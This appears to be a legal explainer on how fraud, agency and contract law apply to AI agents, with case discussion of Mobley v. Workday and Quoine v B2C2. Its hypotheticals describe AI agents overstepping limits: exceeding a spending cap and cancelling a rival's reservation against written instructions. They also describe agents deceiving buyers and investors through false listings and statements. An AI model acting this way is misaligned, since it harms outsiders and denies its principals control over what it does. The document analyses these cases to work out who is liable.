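# AI agents and laws that assume a human actor

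## How the law connects an act to a person and a state of mind

Many legal rules apply only when a person acted with a particular state of mind. Fraud requires an intent to deceive or something close to it, most serious crimes require a guilty mind, and a contract requires the parties to agree. Legislators and judges made these rules for human beings and later extended them to companies, which act through human beings. AI agents, programs that carry out whole tasks by themselves, now write to customers, place orders and set prices without anyone reviewing each step. When an agent does something that would be fraud if a human did it, a court has to look for a human or company behind the act and often has to determine that human's or company's state of mind.

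### Agents and persons

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that chooses and carries out steps towards a goal with little or no human review of each step. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* similarly defines one as a system that perceives and acts on its environment with some autonomy, using tools to reach specific goals. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a catalogue of deployed systems, included only products that made consequential decisions without continuous user input, though they could still depend on the user for critical ones.

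The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the body that reviews the law of England and Wales, gives the example of a person who tells an AI agent to plan and book a holiday. The agent picks a destination, searches for rooms, keeps to a budget and pays, and it may negotiate with the hotel's own AI agent. No human decided on that room at that price. Older software did not separate the person from the result in this way. Herbosch's *Liability for AI Agents* (2025) compares a traditional program to a vending machine, where a coin and a button produce the drink that the maker specified. A spam filter trained on examples, however, works out its own sorting rules, and its developer may never have written any of them.

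Lawyers have long used the word "agent" to mean a person who acts for another, the principal, with the principal's consent and under the principal's control. A buyer who orders stock for a department store is a legal agent. Because a legal agent has to be a person, an AI agent does not qualify.

A person, in law, is a human being or an entity that can hold rights and that others can sue or prosecute. The law creates this status. The Law Commission describes it as a bundle of rights and obligations, such as owning property, making contracts and going to court in one's own name, and points out that temples in India and a river in New Zealand have a form of it. Nothing in the idea of personhood rules out software, but lawmakers have not granted it that status. By default, the words "person" and "whoever" in an Act of Congress cover individuals, companies and other associations. *Do Automated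 Trading Systems Dream of Manipulating the Price of Futures Contracts?* (Scopino, 2016) observes that this leaves out computers and programs. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reached the same result for AI agents in August 2026, when it read "whoever" in the federal computer-hacking statute to mean a person, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026).

Some American states have gone further and ruled out legal personhood for AI in advance. *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) lists Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio?* adds Tennessee, which The Regulatory Review still listed as pending in June 2026. *Utah HB 249* bars government bodies from recognising legal personhood in artificial intelligence, bodies of water, atmospheric gases or astronomical objects.

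### A scale of mental states

Rules differ in the state of mind they require. The tidiest scale is the set of four mental states in the *Model Penal Code*, a template for American criminal law that the American Law Institute published in 1962. The Code is not itself law, but many legislatures have adopted all or part of it, as Open Casebook's *The Model Penal Code's Answer* explains. The *2022 New Jersey Revised Statutes*, for example, contain the four mental states in nearly the same words. A fifth level, strict liability, requires no mental state.

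Take a shopkeeper who sells a rucksack under a label that reads "waterproof". The rucksack leaks and ruins the buyer's laptop.

- **Purpose.** She stuck the label on to fool buyers. Deceiving them was her "conscious object", in the Code's phrase.
- **Knowledge.** The supplier attached the labels. She has watched the bag leak and leaves them on because peeling them off is tedious. She has no wish to fool anyone, but she knows that the label is false and is practically certain that buyers will believe it.
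- **Recklessness.** Two customers have brought back wet bags. She suspects a bad batch and goes on selling. She consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk.
- **Negligence.** The wet bags are in the returns bin, where any careful shopkeeper would have seen them. She never looked. She was unaware of the risk and should have been aware of it.
- **Strict liability.** She tested a sample and checked the supplier's certificate, which turns out to be a forgery. Under a rule that simply forbids selling goods with a false description, she is liable anyway.

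The important line runs between recklessness and negligence. Above it, a court needs to find something that was actually in the shopkeeper's head. Below it, a court compares her conduct with that of an imaginary careful shopkeeper, and her thoughts hardly matter. (The Code's criminal version of negligence is harsher to prove than the ordinary civil one, since it requires a gross departure from reasonable care.)

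Two further provisions of the Code matter for AI agents. If a criminal statute does not specify a mental state, the prosecution must prove at least recklessness, so strict liability is an exception that a legislature must choose plainly. A person who is aware of a high probability that a fact exists counts as knowing it, unless she actually believes that it does not exist. The shopkeeper therefore cannot claim ignorance by refusing to open a returns bin when she is fairly sure what is in it.

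### Proving what somebody meant

Nobody can observe an intention, and confessions are rare, so judges and juries infer the state of mind from what the defendant did and from the circumstances. If the shopkeeper cut off a manufacturer's tag that read "not for wet weather", a jury can infer from that act that she meant to deceive. Judges and juries often infer recklessness in the same way. In a passage that Scopino quotes, the US futures regulator, the CFTC, describes recklessness as conduct so careless that it is "very difficult to believe the actor was not aware" of it.

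Inferring a state of mind from conduct works because the person who acted is also the person whose mind is in question. With an AI agent, the software acts, but the state of mind in question is the owner's. A pattern of sly product listings may reveal a good deal about what the software was optimising for but very little about its owner. Scopino cites practitioners who foresaw that a high-speed trading firm could say its trades were an unanticipated response of its algorithm to the market, including to other algorithms that nobody could have predicted. The useful evidence is then the instructions the owner typed, the tests she ran or skipped, the complaints she received, and what she did next. If she reads a third complaint and leaves the agent running, that decision supplies the missing state of mind.

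Companies posed a version of this problem long before computers did, since a company has no mind either. The solution was attribution, which treats an act or a state of mind as belonging to a particular person. The law treats a company as knowing what the people acting for it know. American appeals courts disagree on whether one employee must have had the whole guilty state of mind or whether a plaintiff may assemble it from several, but Scopino notes that on either view it has to come from human beings. The Law Commission similarly says that English criminal law generally attributes a natural person's actions and state of mind to the company. If the only "knowledge" that the rucksack leaks is in a language model's context, no person has knowledge that the law can attribute in this way.

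### Three routes to a human or a company

An AI agent cannot be held liable for what it did, so either someone else is liable or no one is. The most direct way to hold a person liable is through that person's own fault. Someone who tells an AI agent to deceive customers has deceived them using a tool, and the software's independence changes little. Someone who deploys an agent without testing it may be negligent. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group that issues statements on how English law applies to new technology, covered accidental harm in *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*. According to Whittaker's summary in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, the taskforce's view is that a careless user of AI will probably be liable for foreseeable harm, as will the developer of a narrowly targeted application, but the maker of a general-purpose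 model will mostly not be liable for uses it could not foresee.

A court can instead attribute the software's act to a person, much as it treats a letter as the act of whoever sent it. In the Taskforce's view, a business that presents a chatbot as speaking for it will generally be liable for the chatbot's careless misstatements. The Ninth Circuit's hacking case also depended on attribution. Amazon had sued Perplexity, whose AI agent shops on Amazon's site for its users, and the court thought it likely that the user, not Perplexity, was the one who "accesses" Amazon's computers, as the JOLT Digest recounts. The court found "little to no existing caselaw" on how to allocate responsibility for AI agents, ZwillGen reports. This kind of attribution covers only the act, so if the rule also requires intent, a court must still find that intent in a person.

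The remaining route is liability without fault. A manufacturer may owe compensation for a defective product however careful it was. In Britain, this rule currently covers AI inside a physical product such as a robot, but probably not pure software. The Law Commission intends to review that limit. Under vicarious liability, employers pay for the wrongs of their employees without being at fault themselves. Whittaker explains that the Taskforce rejected applying this to AI agents because it requires a wrong by another person, and an AI system is not a person. Where AI is involved, vicarious liability applies only if a human employee did something wrongful while using it.

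### How a rule can fail

Suppose the shopkeeper moves her business online and gives an AI agent a single instruction, to raise profit. The agent finds that bags described as waterproof sell better and adds the word to the listing for a bag that isn't. Nobody told it to do this or read the listing before a customer relied on it.

She wanted profit, which is not the same as wanting to deceive. She did not know about the false listing because she never saw it. The prosecutor's best hope is to prove recklessness, but the Law Commission doubts that this would be easy. It gives the example of a company whose AI system learns that false statements win over investors and sends them out unchecked. In England, it is an offence to knowingly or recklessly make false statements to induce an investment agreement. To be reckless, the company would have to be aware of a risk that the system would send falsehoods,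 and to have taken that risk unreasonably. If it was unaware of the risk, no one is criminally liable, even though investors relied on false statements when they signed.

The shopkeeper's position is probably weaker than this suggests. The same paper calls it well known that AI systems invent things, and describes tests in which models misbehaved despite express instructions not to. Few people will believe an owner who claims in late 2026 never to have heard of the problem. Still, vaguely knowing that language models make mistakes is not the same as consciously disregarding a substantial risk that this one will misdescribe the stock, and an owner who bought a reputable product and tested it may have taken the risk reasonably. On those facts, a rule against fraud does not apply because no person had the required mental state.

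A California statute of 2025 bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously, though they can still dispute causation and foreseeability, according to Baker McKenzie. The statute does not establish that the shopkeeper intended to deceive, and the plaintiff or prosecutor must still prove that intent wherever the rule requires it.

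Making sellers liable for every false listing, whatever their state of mind, would compensate the customer, but some of those sellers may have been unable to prevent the harm. A large retailer that configures its own agent can test and adjust it. The owner of a one-woman shop who subscribes to a ready-made service cannot inspect the training data or change the model. She can only read every listing, which defeats the purpose of the agent, or stop using it. The Law Commission finds the same division of control in medicine, where a hospital controls whether a diagnostic system runs but had little say in its design, while the firm that prepared the training data shaped the system but has no contact with patients.

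How bad it is to hold a blameless person liable depends on the consequence. Strict product liability has always fallen on some blameless people, and one of its purposes is to put the loss on those best able to reduce the harm and insure against it. A shopkeeper who refunds a customer can also insure, or try to recover the money from the developer. Convicting her of a crime for a lie she neither told nor suspected is much harder to defend.

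### Which rules are exposed

Not everyone accepts that there is a gap. Soh, in *Legal dispositionism and artificially-intelligent attributions*, argues that much of it comes from how lawyers picture AI systems. Herbosch finds that AI largely resembles traditional products, and that courts in medical malpractice cases already deal with causes as opaque as a neural network's. The Taskforce is similarly confident about English law. However, *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that the Taskforce left open how liability works when agents act autonomously over many steps, or when several AI systems contribute to a harm. The Law Commission points out that people cause plenty of harm for which nobody is liable, so a gap is a defect only if it defeats the purpose of the rule.

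But the optimists and pessimists can both be right, because they are mostly writing about different rules. The optimists write mostly about accidents. Herbosch covers tort law, chiefly negligence and defective products, and the Taskforce considered only non-deliberate harm, leaving out competition claims and the formation of contracts by AI. Among the pessimists, Scopino writes about market manipulation, and Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, write about doctrines based on the guilty mind.

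AI agents cause the most difficulty for rules that depend on what someone meant, knew or agreed to. These include the rules on fraud, perjury, price fixing and most serious crimes, and to a lesser degree those on contracts and signatures. Negligence law is less affected because it judges conduct against an outside standard, though a victim still has to find a person who was careless. Rules that depend only on what happened are hardly affected. For example, a commodity trading adviser who is required to register with the CFTC and fails to do so is liable whatever the reason, even if the adviser had left the paperwork to an AI agent.

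## Agency law: authority, loyalty and responsibility for wrongs

Agency law is the set of rules for treating one person's act as another's. When a buyer orders stock for a department store, the store owes the money, and when a driver knocks down a cyclist while making deliveries, the driver's employer pays. An AI agent does some of the same jobs as the buyer, but applying these rules to it unchanged mostly fails, because nearly every step in agency law depends on something that only a person can give.

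The standard American account of agency law is the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, which the American Law Institute published in 2006. Courts rely on it heavily, although it is not itself law.

### Consent and control

An agency requires consent from both sides. Suppose the shopkeeper who sells rucksacks asks an assistant to buy stock for her, and he agrees. He is now her legal agent, whatever their contract calls him. She need not watch him work. As Chang (2026) points out in *Algorithm as Agent*, the Restatement requires only that a principal have the right to control the agent's work, even if she never uses it.

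Software cannot agree to anything, and section 1.04 of the Restatement allows only persons to be principals or agents. One of its comments excludes computer programs from both roles: "At present, computer programs are instrumentalities of the persons who use them." If a program malfunctions, even in a way that nobody foresaw, its user is in the same position as the user of any other faulty tool. Kolt (2026) notes in *Governing AI Agents* that the words "at present" leave room for change, and that the drafters cited a single article in support and none of the earlier scholarship on the other side. The definition of a person also includes any entity with the legal capacity to hold rights and incur obligations, so a legislature could make software eligible, but Idaho, Utah and others have passed laws denying it legal personhood.

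### Authority

Actual authority is the power that a principal deliberately gives an agent, expressly or by implication. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2025) illustrates it with an assistant whose boss tells him at 3 p.m. that a document must reach a city 250 miles away by nine the next morning. She picks up the phone before he can ask any questions. He sends the document by FedEx for $150, although the post office would have charged $75. He probably had authority to do so because he reasonably believed she wanted this. If so, she must reimburse him. If he had chartered a plane, he might have had to pay for it himself.

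Half of that test carries over to software, because a court can ask what a sensible assistant would have understood from the instruction the AI agent received. Whether the AI agent believed it had permission is a much stranger question, and Kolt calls any answer to it controversial. The safety net is also missing, because there is no human agent to charge for the plane.

Apparent authority protects people who deal with an agent. *Law at the Speed of AI*, which calls it ostensible authority, explains that it exists when the principal's own words or conduct lead an outsider to reasonably believe that the agent may act for her. Suppose the shopkeeper introduces her assistant to a wholesaler as her buyer but privately tells the assistant to spend no more than $2,000. If the assistant places a $9,000 order, a wholesaler who has not heard of the limit can hold her to it. Desai and Riedl observe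 that without such a rule, principals could keep the profitable bargains and disown the rest.

Apparent authority suits software better than any other rule in agency law, because it depends on what the principal did and what the outsider believed, not on the agent's state of mind. Given section 1.04, a court would still be applying it by analogy. But a shop that connects an AI agent to its trading account and pays for the first ten orders has given the wholesaler good reason to believe that the eleventh is also authorized.

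A principal can also adopt an unauthorised act afterwards, which is called ratification. If she knows the important facts, ratification binds her as if she had authorised the act from the start. She can ratify in words or by keeping the benefit, for example by unpacking the $9,000 of rucksacks and putting them on sale. Desai and Riedl mention a company founder who honoured wrong prices that his AI tools had quoted to customers. If an employee had given those quotes without permission, the founder would have ratified them by honouring them. Because ratification is a later decision by a human, it works almost as well when a program performed the original act.

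### Duties and wrongs

A legal agent owes the principal loyalty. He may not take secret profits, compete with her, help the other side or use her confidential information for himself. This duty exists partly because no instructions can cover every temptation. He must also obey her lawful instructions, stay within his authority, act with care, and tell her what she would want to know. If he cheats her, he can lose his pay and owe her damages.

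An AI agent has no pay to lose, and the threat of a lawsuit can influence it through its developer but not directly. *Agents Aren't Agents*, a position paper by Inyoung Cheong and colleagues, gives the example of a seller who wants a house with a crack in it described as well maintained. A human estate agent refuses because she could lose her licence and the buyers could sue her. A language model without safety guardrails drafts a disclosure that omits the crack. A model with guardrails refuses, but only because its developer gave it a rule against assisting fraud.

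The same problem arises with harm to outsiders. Vicarious liability covers only the wrongs that employees commit within the scope of their employment. American federal courts convict companies of crimes on much the same basis. For this purpose, an employee is an agent whose principal has the right to control how he does the work. The scope of employment includes assigned work, even when the employee does it in a way the employer has forbidden, but not an errand entirely of his own. The employee must commit a complete wrong before the employer has to pay for it. A sales assistant who lies to a customer about a rucksack, for example, both makes a false statement and intends to deceive.

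An AI agent owes nobody a duty, so it cannot commit the wrong that vicarious liability requires. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce rejected vicarious liability for AI agents on similar grounds, and *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) raises the same difficulty for a founder who staffs a start-up with AI agents instead of employees. Lior's answer, summarised in *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), is to amend agency law to recognise programs as agents and to hold their principals strictly liable. The developer and deployer could both be principals and share the liability.

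*Agents Aren't Agents* objects that "scope of employment" makes little sense for software. Courts have asked, for example, whether drunkenness is a normal risk of the job, and have answered differently for sailors and truck drivers. An AI agent does not drink or run personal errands, so every malfunction would fall within the scope of its employment and the company would be liable for all of them. That would amount to strict liability, and a legislature that wants strict liability might as well enact it directly.

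### An AI agent that breaks its instructions

The Restatement avoids these difficulties by treating a program as an instrument. If an AI agent is a tool, whatever it does is its user's act, and nobody needs to ask about consent, authority or scope.

The literature Kolt collects shows that scholars disagree about how well agency law suits AI agents. Scherer argues that agency law has always expected agents to use discretion and sometimes to defy their instructions, so AI agents should not pose a problem for it. Bayern replies that agency law needlessly complicates the response to unexpected behaviour by algorithms. Chesterman thinks it fails where it is most needed. A principal is not liable for acts beyond the agent's actual or apparent authority, and the hardest AI cases are those in which the system has gone beyond its user's direction.

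To see why the choice matters, suppose the shopkeeper gives an AI agent her login at a wholesaler, with a saved card, and the right to edit a reservation list that several shops share. She instructs it in writing to spend at most $2,000 a week and to edit only her own reservations. Before the holidays, the agent orders $9,000 of rucksacks and cancels a rival shop's reservation to free up the stock. It does both using access she gave it.

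*Law at the Speed of AI* notes that principals usually try to escape liability by arguing that no agency existed or that the agent exceeded its limits. If courts apply agency law by analogy, she can make both arguments about the order. She will probably still lose if the wholesaler had filled earlier orders from the same account and knew nothing of the cap, because those facts amount to apparent authority. If courts treat the agent as an instrument, neither argument helps her. A tool has no authority that it could exceed, and the cap was only an instruction to her own software. The order is therefore hers, subject to any relief that contract law gives for mistakes.

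The cancelled reservation is a harder case. If a human assistant had cancelled it, the rival could sue him for deliberate interference. The rival could also sue the shopkeeper, even though she had prohibited what he did in writing, because he acted in the course of his work and for her benefit. With an AI agent, no employee has committed a wrong, so vicarious liability fails. If the agent is treated as her instrument, the cancellation is her own act, but she did not mean to cancel anything, and her written instructions are good evidence of that. The rival is left with a claim that she was careless in giving software such broad editing rights, and negligence law often refuses to compensate purely financial losses.

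The instrument view works well for contracts. It is strict on the user, but she chose the tool and could have set an actual spending limit on the card. For deliberate wrongs, the victim has less recourse than he would against a human assistant's employer, because there is no guilty mind behind the act.

### Controlling an agent that penalties cannot reach

Agency law controls human agents through financial incentives, supervision and the threat of a lawsuit. Kolt uses it to identify problems with AI agents, without claiming that it legally applies to them. His example illustrates problems that business owners have had with human agents for centuries. A user tells an AI agent to make $1 million on a retail platform in a few months from an investment of $100,000. She has not specified the platform, the goods or the advertising, and she will have far less information than the agent about what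 it is doing. The agent may also delegate work to other agents, which agency law normally allows only with the principal's consent or in an emergency.

Kolt thinks the usual remedies work poorly on software. A share of the profits does not motivate a program. Drawing on Oliver, he adds that a program that did care about its own money would have the very conflict of interest that agency law tries to suppress. AI agents also often fail through incompetence rather than greed. When Anthropic let its model run a small shop in 2025, the model turned down good offers and sold goods at a loss, as Desai and Riedl recount. Supervision is expensive when the agent works at superhuman speed, and asking people to check a system meant to outperform them is somewhat circular. Kolt also sees no obvious way to fine or shame an AI agent afterwards. He would rely on new arrangements that make AI agents more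 visible to outsiders and divide liability among the people who build and use them.

Desai and Riedl accept that penalties do not work on software but think this matters less than Kolt supposes. They treat agency law as a list of harms and look for ways to prevent them through engineering. People can restrict what an agent is able to do instead of threatening it. Much online commerce runs through APIs, which let one program make only the requests that another program's owner allows. An AI agent told to buy blueberries for at most $4 a pint cannot buy any unless the shop's system accepts the order. Programmers can also make software report to its user with little room to disobey, whereas a human agent can keep quiet. Desai and Riedl add that Kolt concentrates on harm to principals and neglects the outsiders whom agency law also protects.

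This argument is convincing for limits that can be expressed as a number or a permission. The shopkeeper should not have relied on a written cap when her card issuer could have enforced one, and the wholesaler should not have let one shop's login cancel another's reservation. The argument is less convincing elsewhere. OpenAI's Operator, which Kolt describes, used websites by typing, clicking and scrolling as a person does, so it did not need a channel built for programs. Amazon sued Perplexity over an agent that shops on Amazon's site. No permission setting would have stopped an AI agent from calling a leaky bag waterproof, because an agent that writes listings needs permission to write them.

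In *AI Agents and the Law* (2025), Riedl and Desai argue that computer scientists have paid too little attention to loyalty and to the third parties who deal with an agent. They want developers to train agents in agency law's rules on conflicts of interest, along with the other values developers already try to instil.

*Agents Aren't Agents* raises the question of whom an AI agent should be loyal to under this proposal. The company that trains a model, the company that hosts it, the developer who builds a product on it and the user all shape what it does, and developers' instructions override users' for safety and security reasons. Cheong and colleagues imagine LitAI, a literary agency whose AI agents pitch manuscripts to publishers. The software might favour publishers that have partnerships with LitAI, and the author would have trouble finding out. California licenses human talent agents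 and bars them from splitting fees with employers. Most work that AI agents do has no such rules, and a provider can narrow its remaining duties in its terms of service.

They conclude that an AI agent cannot give its user undivided loyalty, and they do not think it should, since an agent that obeyed only its user would help with crimes. On their analysis, the only plausible legal agent is LitAI itself, with full responsibility for whatever its software does.

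The argument is slightly too broad, because human agents also work under rules that their principals did not write. The Restatement requires obedience only to lawful instructions, and a lawyer who refuses to forge evidence for a client is not considered disloyal. Steering an author towards a business partner, by contrast, is disloyal. A more serious problem, which the paper also describes, is that an outsider can rarely tell whether a safety rule, a commercial interest or an error produced a particular result.

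### Mobley v. Workday

A company can be a legal agent even though its software cannot. The most important American case on this point began in February 2023, when Derek Mobley sued Workday in a federal court in California. He claimed that its software, which companies use to screen job applicants, discriminated by race, age and disability. He did not sue any of the employers. Mobley is a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression. From 2017, he applied for more than a hundred jobs at companies that used Workday's software, and every one turned him down. One rejection came less than an hour after he applied at 12:55 a.m. Another job, he alleges, required the same qualifications as the contract work he was already doing for the same company.

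The federal discrimination statutes cover employers and employment agencies, and Workday argued that a software vendor is neither. In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, Judge Rita Lin (2024) let the case proceed because the statutes define "employer" to include "any agent of" an employer. Lin read those words to cover a third party to whom employers delegate one of their traditional functions, such as rejecting applicants. She agreed that Workday was not an employment agency, because Mobley had not shown that the company finds workers for employers.

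Workday relied on a Ninth Circuit decision that individual supervisors are not liable as agents. Lin answered that this decision protected individuals with limited means and assumed that employers keep tight control over their staff. Neither reason applied to Workday. At the hearing, she had asked its lawyer about a hypothetical vendor that knows its tool screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college, while the employers using the tool do not know. The lawyer conceded that an employer would have to know what was happening before anyone could sue it for intentional discrimination. Without agency liability, it seemed that nobody would be liable. Lin held that Congress had included the word "agent" to close that gap.

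She also refused to distinguish software from people. She reasoned that courts look at the function the employer delegated, not how the agent performs it. Otherwise, a firm that calculated discriminatory pensions by hand would be liable, but could escape liability by selling a program that did the same calculations. Her reasoning does not make every software vendor an agent. If an employer sorts applicants by birth date in a spreadsheet and rejects everyone over forty, the spreadsheet's maker takes no part in the decision. Workday's tools allegedly took part by recommending some candidates and rejecting others.

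Lin wrote of delegating functions to "an automated agent", but the legal agent in her ruling is Workday, a company that can sign contracts, owe duties and defend a lawsuit. The ruling is therefore consistent with section 1.04. Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination because Mobley had not alleged facts showing that Workday intended employers to use its tools in a discriminatory way. The surviving claims are for disparate impact, which means that a practice disproportionately excludes a protected group, whatever anyone intended, so Lin did not need to find a state of mind.

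The theory is weakest on control. An employer cannot inspect Workday's decision rules, so it may not control Workday in the way the Restatement requires. Chang replies that the employer has enough control because it has the right to end the contract, switch features off, audit the results and override individual decisions. That may be right, but customers have similar powers over most software suppliers, including the maker of a spreadsheet. Workday differs from the spreadsheet because the employer hands over the decision to it. Chang's test therefore depends on how much weight the software's output carries. A recommendation that recruiters almost never override would count as a decision. A developer that publishes a model for employers to run themselves would not be their agent. California's employment regulations have taken a similar approach since October 2025, defining an agent as a person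 who performs a traditional employer function on the employer's behalf, including through an automated decision system.

In May 2025, Lin gave preliminary approval to a nationwide collective action on the age claim. According to Chang, Workday processed about 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period. In January 2026, according to HR Dive, Workday argued that the federal age statute does not let job applicants sue over disparate impact. An earlier ruling in the same court had held that it does, but Workday contended that the ruling was no longer valid after *Loper Bright*, the 2024 decision in which the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to regulators' readings of ambiguous statutes. Lin rejected the argument, and in March Workday asked for permission to appeal immediately.

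On 22 June 2026, Lin allowed further claims under California's discrimination statute. She reasoned that the statute can apply even to applicants who live outside California, because Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools from its headquarters there (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*). Miller (2026) describes these as nationwide class claims in *Workday must face nationwide discrimination claims over AI tools*. Lin also held that Workday is liable for its own conduct under the state statute, regardless of whether its customers are liable. She removed a new race claim and a theory about how Workday hires its own staff, because the plaintiffs had added them without her permission.

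None of these rulings decides whether Workday's tools discriminated, or whether Workday was in fact its customers' agent. In September 2026, Chang expected the case to reach summary judgment within the next few years, when a judge assesses the evidence before any trial.

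## Contracts made by AI agents

Contract law handles AI agents better than most fields of law do. A judge decides whether two people made a contract by looking at what each said and did, and what that would reasonably have meant to the other side. What they privately thought rarely matters. If the shopkeeper means to order 20 rucksacks but types 200, a wholesaler with no reason to suspect a mistake has a contract for 200. If her AI agent makes the same mistake, the order looks the same to the wholesaler, so it makes little difference that nobody intended it.

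English judges have long applied this approach to machines. In 1971, Lord Denning held that the owner of a ticket machine makes an offer by holding it out as ready to take money, and that the customer accepts by putting money in. In 2007, the English High Court held that insurers had to honour policies issued by a computer system using criteria they had approved, even policies they did not yet know about. The Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the leading decision on mistakes in automated trading, draws on both cases. States of mind matter again when someone wants to get out of a contract, usually because of a mistake or fraud.

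### Contracts that no human reviewed

American law had rules for contracts made by software before AI agents existed. The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (UETA) is a 1999 model statute that every state except New York has adopted. It defines an "electronic agent" as a program that initiates an action or responds to electronic records without an individual's review. The law firm Proskauer thinks AI agents arguably fit this definition.

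Section 14 of the Act, as worded in the Massachusetts General Court's *Automated transactions; contracts*, allows two electronic agents to form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" their actions or the resulting terms. A human can also make a contract with an electronic agent by taking an action she is free to refuse, if she has reason to know that the action will complete the deal. So if the shopkeeper's AI agent orders from a wholesaler's automated system at 3 a.m., neither side can escape the contract merely because no person reviewed the order. Ordinary contract law still determines the terms.

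According to the drafters' commentary, which Proskauer quotes, "the requisite intention flows from the programming and use of the machine". This is less helpful when one company programs an AI agent and someone else uses it, because their intentions may differ. Proskauer gives the example of a developer that programs its shopping agent to favour a partner retailer, even when the retailer's offer is a poor one for the user. However, Proskauer doubts that such a mild conflict would let the user shift the loss.

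Under the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, a court may not reject a contract solely because an electronic agent helped to form it, so long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The Act contains no test for attribution, so if an AI agent exceeds its user's spending limit, a judge must look to the parties' agreements and general contract law. UETA's commentary is more useful here, because it treats the person who uses a tool as responsible for the tool's results. A user would have a much better argument against being bound if a thief had been running the AI agent with her stolen login.

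In 2024, the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law adopted the Model Law on Automated Contracting, later published with a guide (UNCITRAL, 2025), which covers how to attribute the actions of automated systems. The Model Law has no force until a country enacts it. Under article 7, the parties can agree on a procedure for attributing what an automated system does. If they have not agreed on one, the action is attributed to the person who used the system for that purpose. A court would look for the person with the strongest link to the action, considering who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. That person need not have known what the system was doing, and an unexpected result does not by itself prevent attribution.

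Businesses may soon have standard clauses they can copy to settle such matters in advance. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) is a working draft prepared for the European Law Institute, which has not yet approved it.

The Model Law's drafters also considered a rule for determining what a user knows or intends when a system acts alone. One suggestion was to infer the user's state of mind from the system's design and the circumstances in which the user put it into operation. They dropped the idea because existing legal requirements vary so much, and left the problem to judges.

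### Undoing a mistaken order

Section 10 of UETA has an error rule written for people who press the wrong key in an online shop. An individual who makes an error while dealing with someone else's electronic agent can undo the transaction if the program gave her no opportunity to prevent or correct the error. To do so, she must notify the seller promptly, follow reasonable instructions for returning the goods, and not have benefited from them. The seller cannot remove this right in its terms.

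The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* suggests that section 10 lets users avoid purchases made by their own AI agents if they had no opportunity to prevent or correct the error. That reading is generous, because the section covers an error by an individual, and here the individual may have typed a sensible instruction that her software misread. She could argue that the AI agent is her tool, so its error counts as hers. But the shop can then reply that its checkout displayed a confirmation page and her tool clicked through it.

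If section 10 does not help, the general law of mistake applies. American courts will usually release a mistaken buyer if the seller knew or had reason to know of the mistake, and sometimes if enforcing the deal would be unconscionable. A seller would rarely know, as two examples from Proskauer illustrate. One user asks for running shoes under $100, and the AI agent buys a pair from Britain for £250. Another wants a hotel near a conference in lower Manhattan and gets a room in Queens. Neither seller saw the user's instructions, so both users probably have to pay. They could try to recover the money from the AI agent's developer, but the developer's terms of service will often disclaim responsibility.

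Virginia gives judges more freedom over some contracts. It is one of two states that enacted the Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act (UCITA), which covers deals such as software licences but not sales of goods such as rucksacks. Under the Code of Virginia's *Offer and acceptance; electronic agents* (2000), a court may grant relief for "fraud, electronic mistake, or the like" when two electronic agents form a contract. The mistaken party does not have to prove that anyone on the other side knew about the mistake. But the section defines neither an electronic mistake nor the appropriate relief, so a seller cannot easily predict which contracts courts will uphold.

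UNCITRAL's optional article 8 is more precise. It stops the other party from relying on an automated action if the user could not reasonably have expected the action and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it. A household's order for two hundred boxes of dog food might meet this test, but the hotel room in Queens would not.

### Quoine v B2C2

In the Singapore case, Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and was also its main market-maker, continually offering to buy and sell so that other users could trade. On 13 April 2017, it changed some passwords but forgot to update them in the program that placed its own orders. The program could no longer read prices from other exchanges, so it stopped offering to trade ether for bitcoin. Somebody had disabled the alert that should have revealed the problem, and the remaining orders dwindled over the next six days.

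B2C2, a trading firm, sold on the exchange through a program that its director, Maxime Boonen, had written almost entirely himself. The program normally calculated its prices from the twenty best orders on the exchange. Boonen had given it a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether in case there were too few orders, compared with a market rate of about 0.04 bitcoin.

On the night of 19 April, the fallback price took effect. Meanwhile, the exchange's software calculated that two customers who had borrowed ether could no longer cover their loans, and it automatically bought ether for them at the best available price, which was B2C2's. B2C2 sold 309 ether in thirteen trades at roughly 250 times the market rate, receiving about 3,092 bitcoin instead of the usual 12 or so. One of the customers, Pulsar, owned only about 13.5 bitcoin.

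Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued. Quoine's terms described a filled order as irreversible. A separate risk statement on its website mentioned a right to cancel trades made at an "aberrant value", but the court held that Quoine had not given users enough notice to make this part of the contract. Quoine's main defence was that its customers had bought by mistake. Under Singapore law, a contract is void if one side is mistaken about a fundamental term, such as the price, and the other side actually knows of the mistake. A court can also set a contract aside if the other side should have known of the mistake and acted unconscionably. Quoine therefore had to show what B2C2 knew, although nobody there had been aware of the trades when they happened.

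Because B2C2's program always produced the same output from the same input, four of the five judges traced its prices back to the decisions of its programmer, Boonen. They asked whether, when he wrote the program, he knew or should have known that only a mistaken trader would ever accept the fallback price, and whether he was trying to exploit such mistakes. They also considered anything he learned before the trades took place, because otherwise a trader could discover the other side's error, leave the program running and claim ignorance.

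Boonen passed this test. He had added the fallback price to keep the program from stalling and to protect B2C2 in unusual markets, and he had lowered it twice, the second time from 50 bitcoin to 10. He thought a trade at that price was unlikely and knew nothing about Quoine's broken program. The majority also held that the customers had wrongly assumed the exchange would work properly, but were not mistaken about the price, because both sides' programs had traded as designed. B2C2 won its claim for breach of contract but lost a separate claim that Quoine had held the bitcoin on trust.

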